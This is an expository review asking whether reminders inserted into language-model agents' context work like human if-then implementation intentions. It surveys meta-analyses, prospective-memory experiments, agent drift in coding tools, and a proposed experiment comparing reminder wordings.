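# Do reminders to language models work like human implementation intentions?

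## Implementation intentions, prospective memory and reminders to models

An implementation intention is a plan that ties a specified situation to a specified response, such as "if X happens, I will do Y". Psychologists have studied these plans since the 1990s because people with such plans achieve their goals more often than people who only hold the goal. Developers use reminders that look similar when they run large language models as agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools such as a file editor or a command line. An agent often departs from instructions that it followed at the start, and developers try to prevent this by inserting reminders into the text the model reads. Determining whether these reminders work as human plans do, or only produce similar results, requires some vocabulary from psychology and a basic understanding of how a model uses its input.

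### Goals and if-then plans

Gollwitzer (1999), in *Implementation Intentions*, distinguishes two kinds of intention. A goal intention is a commitment to an end ("I intend to reach x") that leaves open when, where and how the person will act. An implementation intention serves a goal intention by settling those details in advance, in the form "when situation x arises, I will perform response y". Gollwitzer and Oettingen, in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, give the example of someone who wants to eat healthily and plans to ask for a low-fat meal when the waiter takes the order. The waiter taking the order is the cue, meaning the event, time or state that marks when to act.

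A goal without a specific plan can be pursued in many ways, which helps when one of them fails. But when an opportunity to act comes, the person must judge whether it is a good one, compare it with others that may come, and choose which of several goals to serve, and sometimes the opportunity passes before they have decided. Deciding beforehand removes this deliberation, and Gollwitzer describes the effect as "passing the control of one's behavior on to the environment".

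*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* (Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer, 2015) describes the two processes that psychologists propose to explain how implementation intentions work. The mental representation of the situation becomes easier to access, so the person notices the cue more readily. A strong association also forms between the situation and the action, so the person acts quickly, with little effort and without deciding again. Both processes are internal, so a model could show the same outward benefit without having either.

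### Prospective memory

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intended action at the right time later, without being asked to at that moment. Retrospective memory is recalling past information when someone asks for it. The two overlap. Bayen, Rummel and colleagues point out in *Prospective Memory* that a person who must buy bread on the way home has to remember that there is something to do, what it is and when to do it. In an event-based task, the cue is an event, such as passing a bakery. In a time-based task, the cue is a clock time or an interval, such as the ten minutes before spaghetti must come off the stove.

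Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, introduced the laboratory task that most later experiments adapt. Participants work on something absorbing, called the ongoing task, and must also remember to perform another action when a cue appears. In the original version, according to the review *Prospective Memory: Beyond the Cost Debate*, participants did a short-term memory task and pressed a particular key whenever the word "rake" appeared. In a common later version, they decide whether strings of letters are real words and press a special key if a word names an animal. Nobody reminds them during the task. The experimenter counts hits, which are correct responses to the cue, and can also count false alarms, in which participants perform the intended action when it is not due.

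A hit requires both kinds of memory, and Bayen and colleagues describe a statistical model by Smith and Bayen that pulls them apart. Let P be the probability that the participant remembers there is an extra task, M the probability of then recognising the target, and g the probability of guessing "target" when recognition fails. The chance of a hit is

P × [M + (1 − M) × g].

With M at 0.95, g at 0.1 and P at 0.6, a participant would respond to about 57% of the target words, despite knowing them almost perfectly.

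*Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* (Loft, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the gap between remembering a task and doing it in a more lifelike setting. Seventy-nine participants added up household bills on a screen while remembering to do chores in other rooms, such as emptying the washing machine when its light changed colour. They did 65% of the event-based chores on time, although on a multiple-choice test after each block they picked out nearly 90% of the chores they had been asked to do. The cues appeared in rooms that participants had to remember to visit, and they did worse on event-based chores than on time-based ones, the reverse of the usual laboratory result.

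Researchers disagree about how people notice the cue. One theory holds that people must always devote some attention to watching for it. Another accepts that they often do, but holds that a cue can also bring the intention to mind by itself if it stands out, or if the ongoing task already makes people process its defining features. For someone judging whether letter strings are words, "tortoise" is such a cue and the letter "t" is not. Because watching takes attention away from the ongoing task, researchers look for slower or less accurate work on that task. This measure is also disputed, since people may slow down deliberately to give themselves time to notice a target.

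### A plan comes from the person, a reminder from outside

The person who will act forms an implementation intention beforehand, whereas a reminder comes from outside, often near the moment of action. In *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) review "intention offloading", which means placing a cue in the outside world to trigger a delayed intention, such as a phone alert, a sticky note or an object left by the front door. They distinguish reminders that people choose to set from reminders that an experimenter supplies. Someone who sets an alarm has already formed an intention and uses the alarm to help remember it. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) study how trusting that a reminder will come changes the way people maintain an intention.

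A plan and an outside instruction can have almost identical wording. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models* describes an experiment by McFarland and Glisky in which young and older adults played a trivia game and had to press a key whenever the word "state" appeared. Half of them read an instruction that said "when you see the word". The others were given "when I see the word", followed by "I will press the key". Both versions name the same cue and action, but only the second is a commitment by the person who will act.

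Most of what developers write for models resembles the first form. Even an if-then sentence in a prompt is an instruction from someone else. A plan that the model writes for itself before starting work is closer to a human implementation intention, though the model may not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) investigates whether agents follow the planning approach they announce or revert to reacting one step at a time.

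### How a model carries an instruction forward

The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next output. For an agent, it includes the developer's opening instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's earlier output and the results of its tool calls. The model processes this text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and writes one token at a time.

Attention is the operation that lets earlier text affect the next token. In the standard design, the model computes a list of numbers q for the current position, and two lists, kᵢ and vᵢ, for each position i that it can read. It compares q with every kᵢ and turns the results into weights:

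wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of q. It then adds up the vᵢ in proportion to their weights. A model does this many times in parallel and through many layers, with different numbers each time. Since each set of weights sums to one, any text that enters the context competes with an instruction for a share. It need not win much of it: a strong match between q and the instruction can keep the instruction's weight high in a very long context. Nor does a low weight in one place prove that the instruction has lost its influence, which may travel through other layers or through text the model has already written.

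Ordinary use does not change a language model's trained parameters, so within a session an instruction can affect later output only through the text in the context and the computations the model has made from it. If an agent saves a note to a file, the note has no effect until its contents are back in the context. A person, by contrast, can keep the intention to buy bread in long-term memory through a day's work without seeing anything that mentions bread.

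Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a coding agent whose system prompt tells it to run the tests after every edit. The agent does this for the first few turns but stops after 20 tool calls, when file contents and command output have piled up in the conversation, even though the instruction is still in its context. This is a case of drift, a growing departure from the original goal or instructions over a long interaction. Bui attributes it to attention moving towards recent messages, and reports seeing it consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls with OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. Bui observed the agent's behaviour but did not measure attention weights, so the lapse is better established than its explanation.

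An instruction can also disappear from the context, unlike in Bui's example, where it was still there. Models can read only a limited amount of text, so agent software shortens the conversation as it approaches the limit. OpenDev replaces older tool results with short pointers when the context is 80% full, and at 99% it has a model summarise the middle of the conversation. The summary might omit a request the user made halfway through, and the agent would then have to reopen the saved transcript to find it.

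### Six ways to keep a coding agent testing

For a language model, a reminder is text added to the input that restates or points to a goal or instruction the model already has. Developers use several forms of reminder, and some related devices that are not strictly reminders. The wording below is illustrative.

| Intervention | What the coding agent reads | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Goal restated | "The aim is a program that works." | Whenever the developer repeats it |
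| Sentence at the end of a prompt | "Remember to run the tests after every edit." | Once, as the last line of the request |
| Triggered reminder | "You changed the parser and have not run the tests." | When outside software detects an edit with no test run |
| Periodic reminder | "Check whether any tests are due." | Every ten tool calls, whether or not anything has changed |
| To-do list kept in context | "Edit parser: done. Run tests: pending." | At each step, as the agent updates the list |
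| Standing if-then rule | "If you have just edited a file, run the tests next." | From the start, in the system prompt |

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tests a closing sentence of this kind, which asks the model to follow all the formatting instructions, together with a prominent heading above the instruction itself. OpenDev uses triggered reminders. After each round of work, eight detectors check the conversation for conditions such as a failed tool call with no retry, five or more file reads in a row, or a claim to have finished while items remain on the to-do list. When a detector fires, the software adds a short message to the end of the conversation and labels it as coming from the user. The software limits repeats, so the reminder about unfinished items appears at most twice.

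*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) places agents in a simulated week of errands and compares several memory aids. In one, the agent keeps a running list of pending intentions and their expected cues. In another, a reminder prompts the agent every 30 or 60 simulated minutes to consider checking sources such as the clock or email. In a third, the agent can turn on this reminder itself and choose the interval, which is about the closest these experiments come to a person setting an alarm.

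These devices differ in how much the model must do itself. Under the standing rule, the agent must recognise that an edit has just happened and connect it with the tests. This arrangement is closest in form to an implementation intention. Under a triggered reminder, the software detects the edit, so an agent that then runs the tests is following a new request, and its success is weak evidence of prospective memory. A periodic reminder falls in between, since it mentions the tests but leaves the agent to judge whether they are due.

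OpenDev also lets developers attach scripts, called hooks, that run at set points and can block a tool call. A hook could stop the agent from committing code until the tests had run. The model would not need to remember to run them, so that kind of success does not belong in the comparison with implementation intentions.

### Three senses of "behaves like"

In the weakest sense, people and models are alike if they show the same pattern of successes and failures when conditions change, for example if both forget more often when the ongoing task gets harder. Mittal claims only this similarity, calling the model pattern a "functional analog" of prospective memory and interpreting the effects of load in terms of behaviour.

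A stronger sense of "work like" requires the same functional parts. People must retain an intention, detect the cue, retrieve the action and fit it into what they are doing, and they can fail at one of these while managing the others. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for one such split in models. In one example, a cello is in the trunk of a taxi, and many turns later the user says they have arrived. The model should mention the cello. A separate test uses the same conversation but asks directly where the cello is. A model that answers correctly but doesn't mention the cello on arrival has retained the information but failed to act on it, which is common in long conversations.

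Engineers have built the parts of prospective memory into some systems. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a framework that separates maintaining an intention from acting on it in context, and *ProMemAgent* (2026) attaches event-based and time-based cues to stored facts. Both draw explicitly on the psychology of prospective memory. They show that software around a model can divide the work as human memory does, but not whether a model without that software does the same.

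In the strongest sense, reminders to language models work like implementation intentions only if the corresponding parts do their jobs by the same process. The language model would need something corresponding to heightened access to the cue and a strengthened link from cue to action. Behaviour alone cannot show whether it has these, because different processes could produce the same forgetting curve. A person may forget an instruction after a delay because retrieval from long-term memory fails, while a language model may forget it because newer text outweighs the old. Psychologists have the same problem when studying people. Bayen and colleagues note that P in the model above measures whether people remember that something is due, but does not reveal which processes are involved in remembering it.

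*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to language models the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which are standard in cognitive science: the problem a system solves, the procedure by which it solves it, and the physical realisation of that procedure. The three senses of likeness draw similar distinctions but do not correspond exactly to Marr's levels. Researchers disagree about how far findings at one level support conclusions about the next. In a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* debate over what language models can show about human language, the commentators Resnik and Nair and Phillips object that a match in behaviour does not by itself justify conclusions about the underlying procedure. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies by defending the expectation that models and people converge on similar mechanisms, while accepting that important differences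 remain.

### The properties to compare

Researchers can check several properties of human planning and prospective memory against models, and the coding agent shows what each would look like.

The first question is whether the if-then form helps, since that benefit is what makes implementation intentions interesting. If it does, the agent should run the tests more often when told "if you have edited a file, run the tests" than when told "keep the program working". This comparison is hard to make fairly because the if-then sentence also contains more information, and a model might benefit only from the added detail. The second question is whether the agent notices the cue unprompted, which means running the tests after an edit when no message has just mentioned them. The measure has to include false alarms, because an agent that ran the tests after every action would never miss an edit, even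 if it hadn't noticed any.

A difficult bug may cause the agent to neglect the testing rule, and the rule may make the agent worse at fixing the bug. In people, if-then plans are supposed to work well even under heavy mental load.

Fading is a decline in an instruction's effect as the delay, the number of turns or the context length grows. Reminder fatigue is a narrower effect, in which earlier reminders weaken the response to later ones, with need and context length held equal. If an agent ignores its tenth reminder, the cause may be fading rather than fatigue, because its context is also much longer than it was at the first reminder.

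Persistence is whether the agent keeps testing after the reminders stop, and transfer is whether the habit extends to cases the wording did not name, such as when a script changes a file without the agent opening the editor. An intention must also end at some point. *ProMemAgent* cites the finding that when people complete an intention, it is deactivated and its cue no longer triggers it. Likewise, an agent should stop testing once its user withdraws the testing rule.

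## What if-then plans do for people

People who become more committed to a goal often fail to change their behaviour to match. Wieber and colleagues cite an analysis of experiments that raised people's commitment by a medium-to-large amount but changed their behaviour by only half as much. Most of this gap comes from people who firmly intend to act but do not. If-then plans should help these people in particular, and psychologists have tested this in several hundred experiments.

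### How large the effect is

The best-known figure comes from Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*. They combined 94 independent tests, with more than 8,000 participants in all, and found an average effect of d = 0.65. This measure, Cohen's d, expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ is the average score of people with a plan, M₂ is the average score of people without one, and s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a d of 0.65 means that the average planner does better than about 74% of people without a plan. Most of the 94 tests compared planners with people who already held the same goal, so the figure mainly reflects what a plan adds to a goal.

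When the outcome is whether or not a person does something, a common way to calculate d is to divide one group's odds of acting by the other's and multiply the natural logarithm of the result by about 0.55. The Behavioral Scientist, a website on applied behavioural science, describes a study by Sheeran and Orbell of 114 women invited for cervical screening by a rural English medical practice. The researchers asked some of the women to specify when, where and how they would make the appointment. Medical records showed that 92% of these women attended within three months, compared with 69% of the others, which converts to a d of about 0.9. But both groups were already highly motivated, and only half of the women who received the questionnaire returned it. Wieber and colleagues list benefits for other patients, including stroke survivors and people with epilepsy, who took their medication more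 reliably after making plans.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) draws on far more evidence. Across 642 tests, it found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought process, a feeling or a behaviour, with behaviour the lowest. *Implementation Intentions*, by the gamification consultant Yu-kai Chou (2026), reports that the paper's average was 0.27 across the 301 tests of behaviour change and 0.36 across all 642.

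Even these lower figures may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a clear benefit. In 2006 this problem did not seem serious, because published and unpublished studies had almost the same average. In the larger collection, Sheeran and colleagues found strong evidence of publication bias and tried two corrections. Trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the results are symmetrical around their average, barely changed the estimate. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over several models of how publication bias might have affected the results, reduced it to 0.15 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.22).

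| Estimate | d | Share of people without a plan whom the average planner outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| 94 tests (2006) | 0.65 | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes (2025) | 0.36 | 64% |
| 301 of those tests, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61% |
| 642 tests after trim-and-fill | 0.35 | 64% |
| 642 tests after robust Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 56% |

A plan with no effect would give 50% in the last column. The two corrections differ by more than a factor of two, and nobody can observe the missing studies, so it is unclear which is more accurate. Both leave an effect above zero, but much smaller than the 2006 figure that popular accounts still quote.

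Other reviews report a wide range of effects. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 42 studies of nearly 13,000 children and found an average effect size of 0.31. They also cite an average of 0.54 from Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020), in *Changing behavior using the model of action phases*. That average combines earlier meta-analyses, whose results ranged from 0.24 to 0.99, so any publication bias in them affects it too.

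### Testing the two proposed processes

According to Gollwitzer, a plan works by making its cue easier to detect and by linking the cue to the action. Researchers have tested both ideas by measuring how quickly people recognise words. In an experiment that Wieber and colleagues review, every participant had the goal of collecting a food coupon on the way from the laboratory to the cafeteria, and some also planned when, where and how they would do it. Before setting off, they all judged whether strings of letters were real words. Five of the words described the situation named in the plan. The planners recognised these words faster than the other participants, and 80% of the planners collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others.

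The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether easier access to the cue explained why planners collected more coupons. If planning helps only by making the cue more accessible, planners should have no advantage over non-planners who recognise the cue words equally fast. The results fitted this prediction, as planning no longer had a significant effect on coupon collection once the analysis accounted for recognition speed. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since the researchers measured speed before anyone reached the cafeteria. But they did not vary speed independently of planning, so planning might have produced both the faster recognition and the extra coupons in another way, such as by making participants take the errand more seriously.

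A later experiment by Webb and Sheeran also looked for the link between cue and action. Participants had the goal of responding quickly and correctly to words and non-words. One group also planned to press the non-word button especially fast whenever they saw "avenda", an invented word. The control group studied "avenda" for 30 seconds so both groups would be equally familiar with it.

During the test, another word flashed on the screen for 17 milliseconds before each target, too briefly for participants to see it consciously. Planners responded faster to "avenda" after a neutral word, which suggests that the cue had become easier to access. They also responded faster to "press" after a flash of "avenda", which suggests that the cue had begun to bring the action to mind. Afterwards they found "avenda" sooner in word-search puzzles, and both gains in speed helped to explain this advantage.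 The same researchers got a similar result when they repeated the coupon experiment with both measures.

The 30 seconds of study control for exposure to the cue word. An if-then plan mentions its cue, and just reading a word makes people quicker to recognise it, so without this control the experiment could not have separated the effect of planning from the effect of reading the word. Anyone testing if-then rules on a language model has the same problem, because a rule that names the cue also puts the cue word in the context.

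Other experiments suggest that plans make people notice their cues even when noticing hurts their performance. When participants listened to one headphone channel and ignored the other, they did worse on the channel they were following if their planned cue played in the ignored one. The cue drew their attention even though they had no reason to listen for it there.

### What "automatic" means

Psychologists describe action under an if-then plan as automatic, meaning, among other things, that it is immediate and takes little mental effort. In one study, people who had planned when to speak up in a conversation did so with less delay after the moment they had chosen. To test whether plans reduce mental effort, researchers had participants follow a moving target on a screen while pressing a button for some stimuli and not for others. Planners responded faster to the stimulus named in their plan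 and followed the target just as well as the control group. The evidence is mixed on whether a plan removes all the effort of remembering.

Finally, the person does not need to decide again when the cue appears. In experiments that flashed the cue too briefly for participants to see, those who had made a plan still read words related to the planned action faster and began the action sooner.

People can still override an if-then plan when following it costs them money. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) describes three experiments in which 240 students had to pick one of two correct cards as quickly as possible. One correct card always appeared before the others, so choosing it was the fastest way to reach the goal, but it brought a penalty. When the penalty was pressing the space bar repeatedly, students with only a goal chose the early card less often as the experiment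 went on, falling from 73% in the first quarter to 63% in the last, while students with an if-then plan kept choosing it, at 74% and then 77%. When the penalty was losing money, students with a plan gave up the card more sharply than those with only a goal, dropping from 72% to 31%, compared with a fall from 60% to 39%.

Most of this evidence comes from short laboratory tasks in which the action is a key press or a spoken word. It supports the claim that a plan can make someone start an action automatically, but not that a plan can make them finish a long or unpleasant one. For example, a cue can prompt a student to open a book without making the student read it.

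### Commitment, difficulty and wording

A plan works only for someone who wants the goal. *Psychology of Planning*, a review by Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), reports that if-then plans had an effect around zero on physical activity in groups with little intention to exercise and a small-to-medium effect in groups with strong intentions, according to the news site Silicon Canals. The two-process account allows for this because it holds that the cue becomes more accessible only once the goal is active. The link formed by the plan would therefore depend on the goal, unlike a reflex, which operates whatever the person wants.

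Plans also help more when the goal is difficult. Chou cites a study by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter in which students named personal projects they meant to complete. They completed 62% of the difficult projects they had a plan for and 22% of those they had no plan for. For easy projects, the figures were 84% and 78%. The students chose whether to plan, so the difference may partly reflect which projects they cared about most. *Self-regulatory Problems*, a research summary on if-then plans, similarly concludes from several studies that when little stands in the way, a goal and some confidence can be enough, and a plan may be unnecessary. Breitwieser and Reinelt also found larger effects in studies of younger children and, in some of their analyses, in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, who have more trouble regulating their behaviour.

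The wording of the plan seems to matter, though the evidence is less direct than it appears. According to Silicon Canals, if-then plans had an average effect of 0.43 in the 642-test analysis, compared with 0.29 for plans written as schedules, such as "At 7am I will go for a walk". Rehearsal also helped. Chou gives an effect of 0.45 for plans that people rehearsed at least once and 0.33 for unrehearsed plans.

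These averages come from different studies, which may differ in more than the wording of the plans. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, point out that Sheeran and colleagues could classify a plan as if-then only when they could find out its wording. This favoured laboratory studies, in which researchers usually give participants a finished plan, over studies in which participants write their own plans and the published article does not list them. Part of the advantage of if-then plans could therefore come from laboratory conditions.

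Melum and Martiny-Huenger define if-then plans strictly, building on Hagger and Luszczynska's *Implementation Intention and Action Planning Interventions in Health Contexts* (2014). A plan must name a cue that the person can perceive and a response that they can carry out directly, and it must clearly connect the two. An office worker's plan to go out and buy a salad if they feel hungry at work qualifies. "Going for a run on Thursday at 6pm" does not, because the person may not notice when it is 6pm, and they may also forget the preparation that a run requires. Twelve comparisons, with 2,399 adults in total, tested diet plans that met this standard. The planners reported eating 0.29 of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day than control groups whom researchers had encouraged to make the same change.

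A plan can also be too specific. Silicon Canals reports that Gollwitzer and Sheeran, in their review, note that a firm link between cue and response can backfire when a similar situation calls for a different response, or when a good opportunity arises outside the planned situation. Bieleke and colleagues describe a trial with 133 British office workers in which some planned for ten particular obstacles to exercise, such as a closed gym, and others for a single general one, "If I'm tempted not to be physically active". Two months later, both groups reported more activity than before, and the general cue had worked as well as the specific ones. The cue has to be recognisable but not necessarily detailed, and people can presumably recognise a temptation when they feel it, even if they did not predict its cause.

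### Results outside the laboratory

How researchers measure behaviour makes a large difference to the effects they find. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) cites a review of planning and health behaviour that found effects between 0.14 and 0.37 on objective measures, and between 0.19 and 0.77 on self-reports. Someone who has just written a plan to eat more fruit may remember eating more than they did, or want to please the researcher. The diet studies that Melum and Martiny-Huenger combined all relied on self-reports.

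Wang and colleagues' analysis covers a method that combines if-then plans with mental contrasting, in which people imagine a result they want and then the obstacles to it. Across 24 trials, the average effect was 0.34, or 0.24 after trim-and-fill. Two very large trials, which included 13,909 of the 15,907 participants, tested whether the method helped students complete online courses. The effects were only 0.09 and 0.06. The overall average is much higher because the analysis gives small trials more weight than their share of participants would.

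A similar drop appears in a study of voting. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, Nickerson and Rogers studied 287,228 registered Democrats and assigned some of them to receive a phone call asking when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. According to The Behavioral Scientist, turnout was 43.8% among those assigned to a call and 42.9% among those who received none, which converts to a d of about 0.02. Many people never answered the phone, and the estimated effect on those who did was 4.1 percentage points. Because the comparison group got no call, some of this effect may come from being reminded of the election rather than from making a plan.

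*The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, by Carrera and colleagues, reports a trial at a private gym in which planning did not increase attendance. The researchers randomly divided 877 people into two groups. One group chose the days and times they would visit over the next two weeks, while the other recorded the days they had exercised in the previous two. The estimate was precise, so having too few participants is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

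One possible reason is that people have too many opportunities to go to the gym. *Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance?* (2019), a conference paper on a follow-up experiment, notes that planning seems to work better when people have limited chances to act. Someone who skips the gym on Tuesday can go on Wednesday, whereas voting has a deadline. Exercise also has to be repeated, while voting and screening each require a single action.

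The gym members chose days and times, which by Melum and Martiny-Huenger's definition is a schedule. A defender of if-then plans could also reasonably object, then, that the gym trial didn't test them. But excluding the trial for that reason would also mean excluding the screening study and the Pennsylvania voting study, where people planned when, where and how to act, which falls short of the strict definition too. Those studies provide some of the best evidence from medical and official records that planning works.

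### Who writes the plan

The experiments give little support to the idea that if-then plans work better when people write their own, even though people can then fit the plan to their circumstances and may feel more bound by it. Chou reports that in a 2009 trial by Armitage, people drank less whether they made their own plans or received them from the experimenter, with no significant difference between the two. In the 642-test analysis, plans built around cues that participants chose themselves had no advantage either.

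Authorship may still matter despite these results, because the poor plans people often write for themselves could offset any benefit of ownership. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants left to themselves may pick obstacles they cannot overcome, or responses that would not work. A researcher's plan avoids these mistakes. In their analysis, people who worked through the method with an experimenter benefited more (0.47) than people who worked from a document or website (0.28). Help with the plan could plausibly explain the difference, but the second group includes the two huge online-course trials, which pull its average down.

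Why a person adopts a plan may matter more than who wrote it. Someone can willingly adopt a plan that a doctor suggests, or resent a plan they wrote on a manager's orders. Research on goals has found that people do better when they pursue a goal for their own reasons than when they feel pressured into it, and Holding, Cunnigham and colleagues (2024) ask whether the same is true of if-then plans.

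In most experiments with ready-made plans, participants adopt the plans. They have already accepted the goal, and the researchers ask them to memorize the plan or repeat it to themselves in the first person. Like these plans, a rule in a language model's system prompt was written by someone else, and the human results suggest that this alone need not weaken the rule. The experiments provide much less evidence about people who only read an instruction and never adopt it.

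## Naming the cue and the action in a prompt

Reminder experiments put people in nearly the same position as a model reading a prompt, because they read a message someone else wrote and then go back to work. These experiments show that a reminder can fail completely if it names the cue but not the action.

### What a reminder has to name

In *Prospective memory: When reminders fail*, Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein (1998) asked students to learn the words "school", "unicorn" and "celery", and to circle any of them that came up later as answers in a word puzzle. Some students saw a 15-second message one or six minutes before each word appeared. One version of the message told them to remember the three words they had studied. Another also told them to remember what they had to do if they saw those words.

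Students who got no reminder circled 42% of the targets. Those reminded only of the words circled 28%, which was not reliably different from the group with no reminder. Those reminded of both the words and the task circled 95%. A fourth group, who were also told to imagine themselves doing the task, circled 76%, so the added instruction did not help.

In a further experiment the action was to press the F10 key, and the reminders displayed the words, the key or both. Students responded to 31% of the targets with no reminder, 36% when reminded of the words, 56% when reminded of the key and 82% when reminded of both. The reminder of the key alone may have helped only the students who also thought of the words. Of the 25 students who got that reminder, 20 said that it had made them think of the words too, and those 20 responded to 67% of the targets. The five who thought only of the key responded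 to 14%.

Reminding students of the target words made the words easier to access, but the students were hardly more likely to press the key. Those who received the reminder solved 89% of the puzzles whose answers were target words, while students without a reminder solved 58%. Everyone who received it could also list the three words afterwards. Easier access to the cue is one of the two processes that psychologists use to explain if-then plans. Guynn and her colleagues conclude that a reminder also has to strengthen the link between cue and action.

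Peper, Alakbarova and Ball (2022), in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, found a similar result with 171 students who learned unrelated word pairs such as "candle" and "elbow". While counting syllables in other words, they had to type "elbow" whenever "candle" appeared. Showing both words at the top of the screen helped them do this, but showing only the cue did not. The small benefit of showing only the action was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the reminders made students slower or less accurate at counting syllables, so showing the pairs probably did not work by making them watch harder for the cue.

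Cue-only reminders did help in two of Peper and colleagues' other experiments, where students pressed the same key for every target. When people have only one easy action to remember, knowing when to act may be enough. These reminders also stayed on the screen, whereas those in the 1998 experiments disappeared at least a minute before the target. Text in a model's context is more like the reminders that stayed on the screen, because it is still available when the cue appears.

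Neither study tests the if-then form separately. The best reminder in the 1998 experiments contained the words "if you ever see", but Peper and colleagues' reminder, which was only two words side by side, also worked. Seeing the cue and the action together may be what helped people, whatever the grammar.

### How to test the if-then form on a model

No published experiment seems to compare an if-then reminder with a restated goal of the same length at the same point in a model's context. Research on implementation intentions and language models tends to use the model to help people plan. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), for example, asks participants to write plans such as packing their swimming gear if they come home from work on Monday.

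Mittal's reminder to follow all the formatting instructions comes closest, but it names neither a cue nor an action. When the model DeepSeek-V3.1 also had five arithmetic problems to solve, it followed its formatting instruction in 72% of responses without the reminder and 100% with it. This may not mean that models need no mention of the cue, because the most effective reminder in the word-puzzle experiment also referred to the words and the action without spelling them out, much as Mittal's sentence refers to the whole instruction.

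In Mittal's comparison, the prompts with the reminder also put the formatting instruction under a prominent heading and left out the writing task that originally came with that instruction. The model therefore had a clearer instruction and less to do, so we cannot credit the improvement to the reminder alone.

A decisive experiment could use the coding agent that has to run the tests after every edit. The system prompt would state this rule in full in every condition, so that no reminder added new information. The software would then insert one of the following texts while the agent was reading files, before its first edit, because a reminder inserted straight after an edit would simply be a request to run the tests.

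| Condition | Inserted text | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | How well the original rule works alone |
| Filler | Meaningless text | The effect of any interruption |
| Goal | "The aim is a program that works." | Restating the purpose |
| Cue | "Keep in mind the times when you edit a file." | Naming only the occasion |
| Action | "Keep in mind that you have to run the tests." | Naming only the response |
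| Plain instruction | "Run the tests after every edit." | Naming the cue and the action |
| If-then rule | "If you have just edited a file, run the tests next." | The if-then form |

The researchers would adjust the wording so that all the inserted texts had the same number of tokens. The most important comparison is between the last two rows, which give the same information in different grammatical forms. If the if-then rule did better than the restated goal but no better than the plain instruction, the benefit would come from naming the cue and the action rather than from the if-then form.

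The filler condition is necessary because meaningless text can change what models do. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) placed different prefixes in front of an instruction and measured how often five models followed it. On average, they followed it 3.8% of the time with no prefix and 26.3% with "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin designers use to fill a page. With three kinds of meaningful prefix, the average was between 45% and 55%. Without the filler condition, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the prefixes' meaning.

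An outcome measure that penalises needless tests as well as missed ones is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of edits the agent tested, FN the number it failed to test, and FP the number of times it ran the tests with nothing new to check. Suppose an agent makes 20 edits. If it tests 15 of them and also runs five needless tests, it scores 0.75. If it runs the tests after each of 100 actions, it catches all 20 edits but scores only 0.33.

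The experiment should cover several models and use several wordings for each condition, since one sentence might do well for reasons unrelated to its form. Researchers would need about 290 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of runs without a missed test. These must be separate runs, because repeated edits within one run are not independent. A clear advantage for the if-then rule would still not show that it works as it does in people, because models may simply follow a familiar format more reliably. They learn from large amounts of computer code, in which "if" followed by an action is one of the most common patterns.

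### When software notices the cue

Some developers have built the pairing of cue and response into the software around the model. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes what it calls cue-anchored memory, a system for coding agents in which every note has a trigger, such as the opening of a particular file. Software checks for the triggers as the agent works and inserts a note when its trigger occurs.

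Saha asked an agent to add a feature to a large open-source project, with four useful notes already stored in memory, including a warning tied to one file. When the agent had to look up the notes itself, it never did so in 114 turns. In two other runs, the software inserted the warning as soon as the agent first touched the file, and it delivered no note at the wrong moment in 75 logged checks. Those runs took 95 and 102 turns, but three runs are too few to show that the notes saved work. All 12 runs in the study produced working code, including those without stored notes, so the notes made no measurable difference to correctness.

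A second experiment tested whether information survives when the agent's software repeatedly summarises the conversation to save space. Saha gave an agent ten facts once, and 106 of the next 108 summaries contained none of them. In another run, the software reinserted the facts from its own store after each of 138 summaries, and all ten were present every time.

These results are good evidence that the software works, but they provide little evidence about whether the model remembers to act. The software detects the cue, as OpenDev's error detectors do, whereas an implementation intention is supposed to make it easier for people to notice the cue themselves. A closer human comparison would be a colleague who watches for the right moment and then reminds the person to act.

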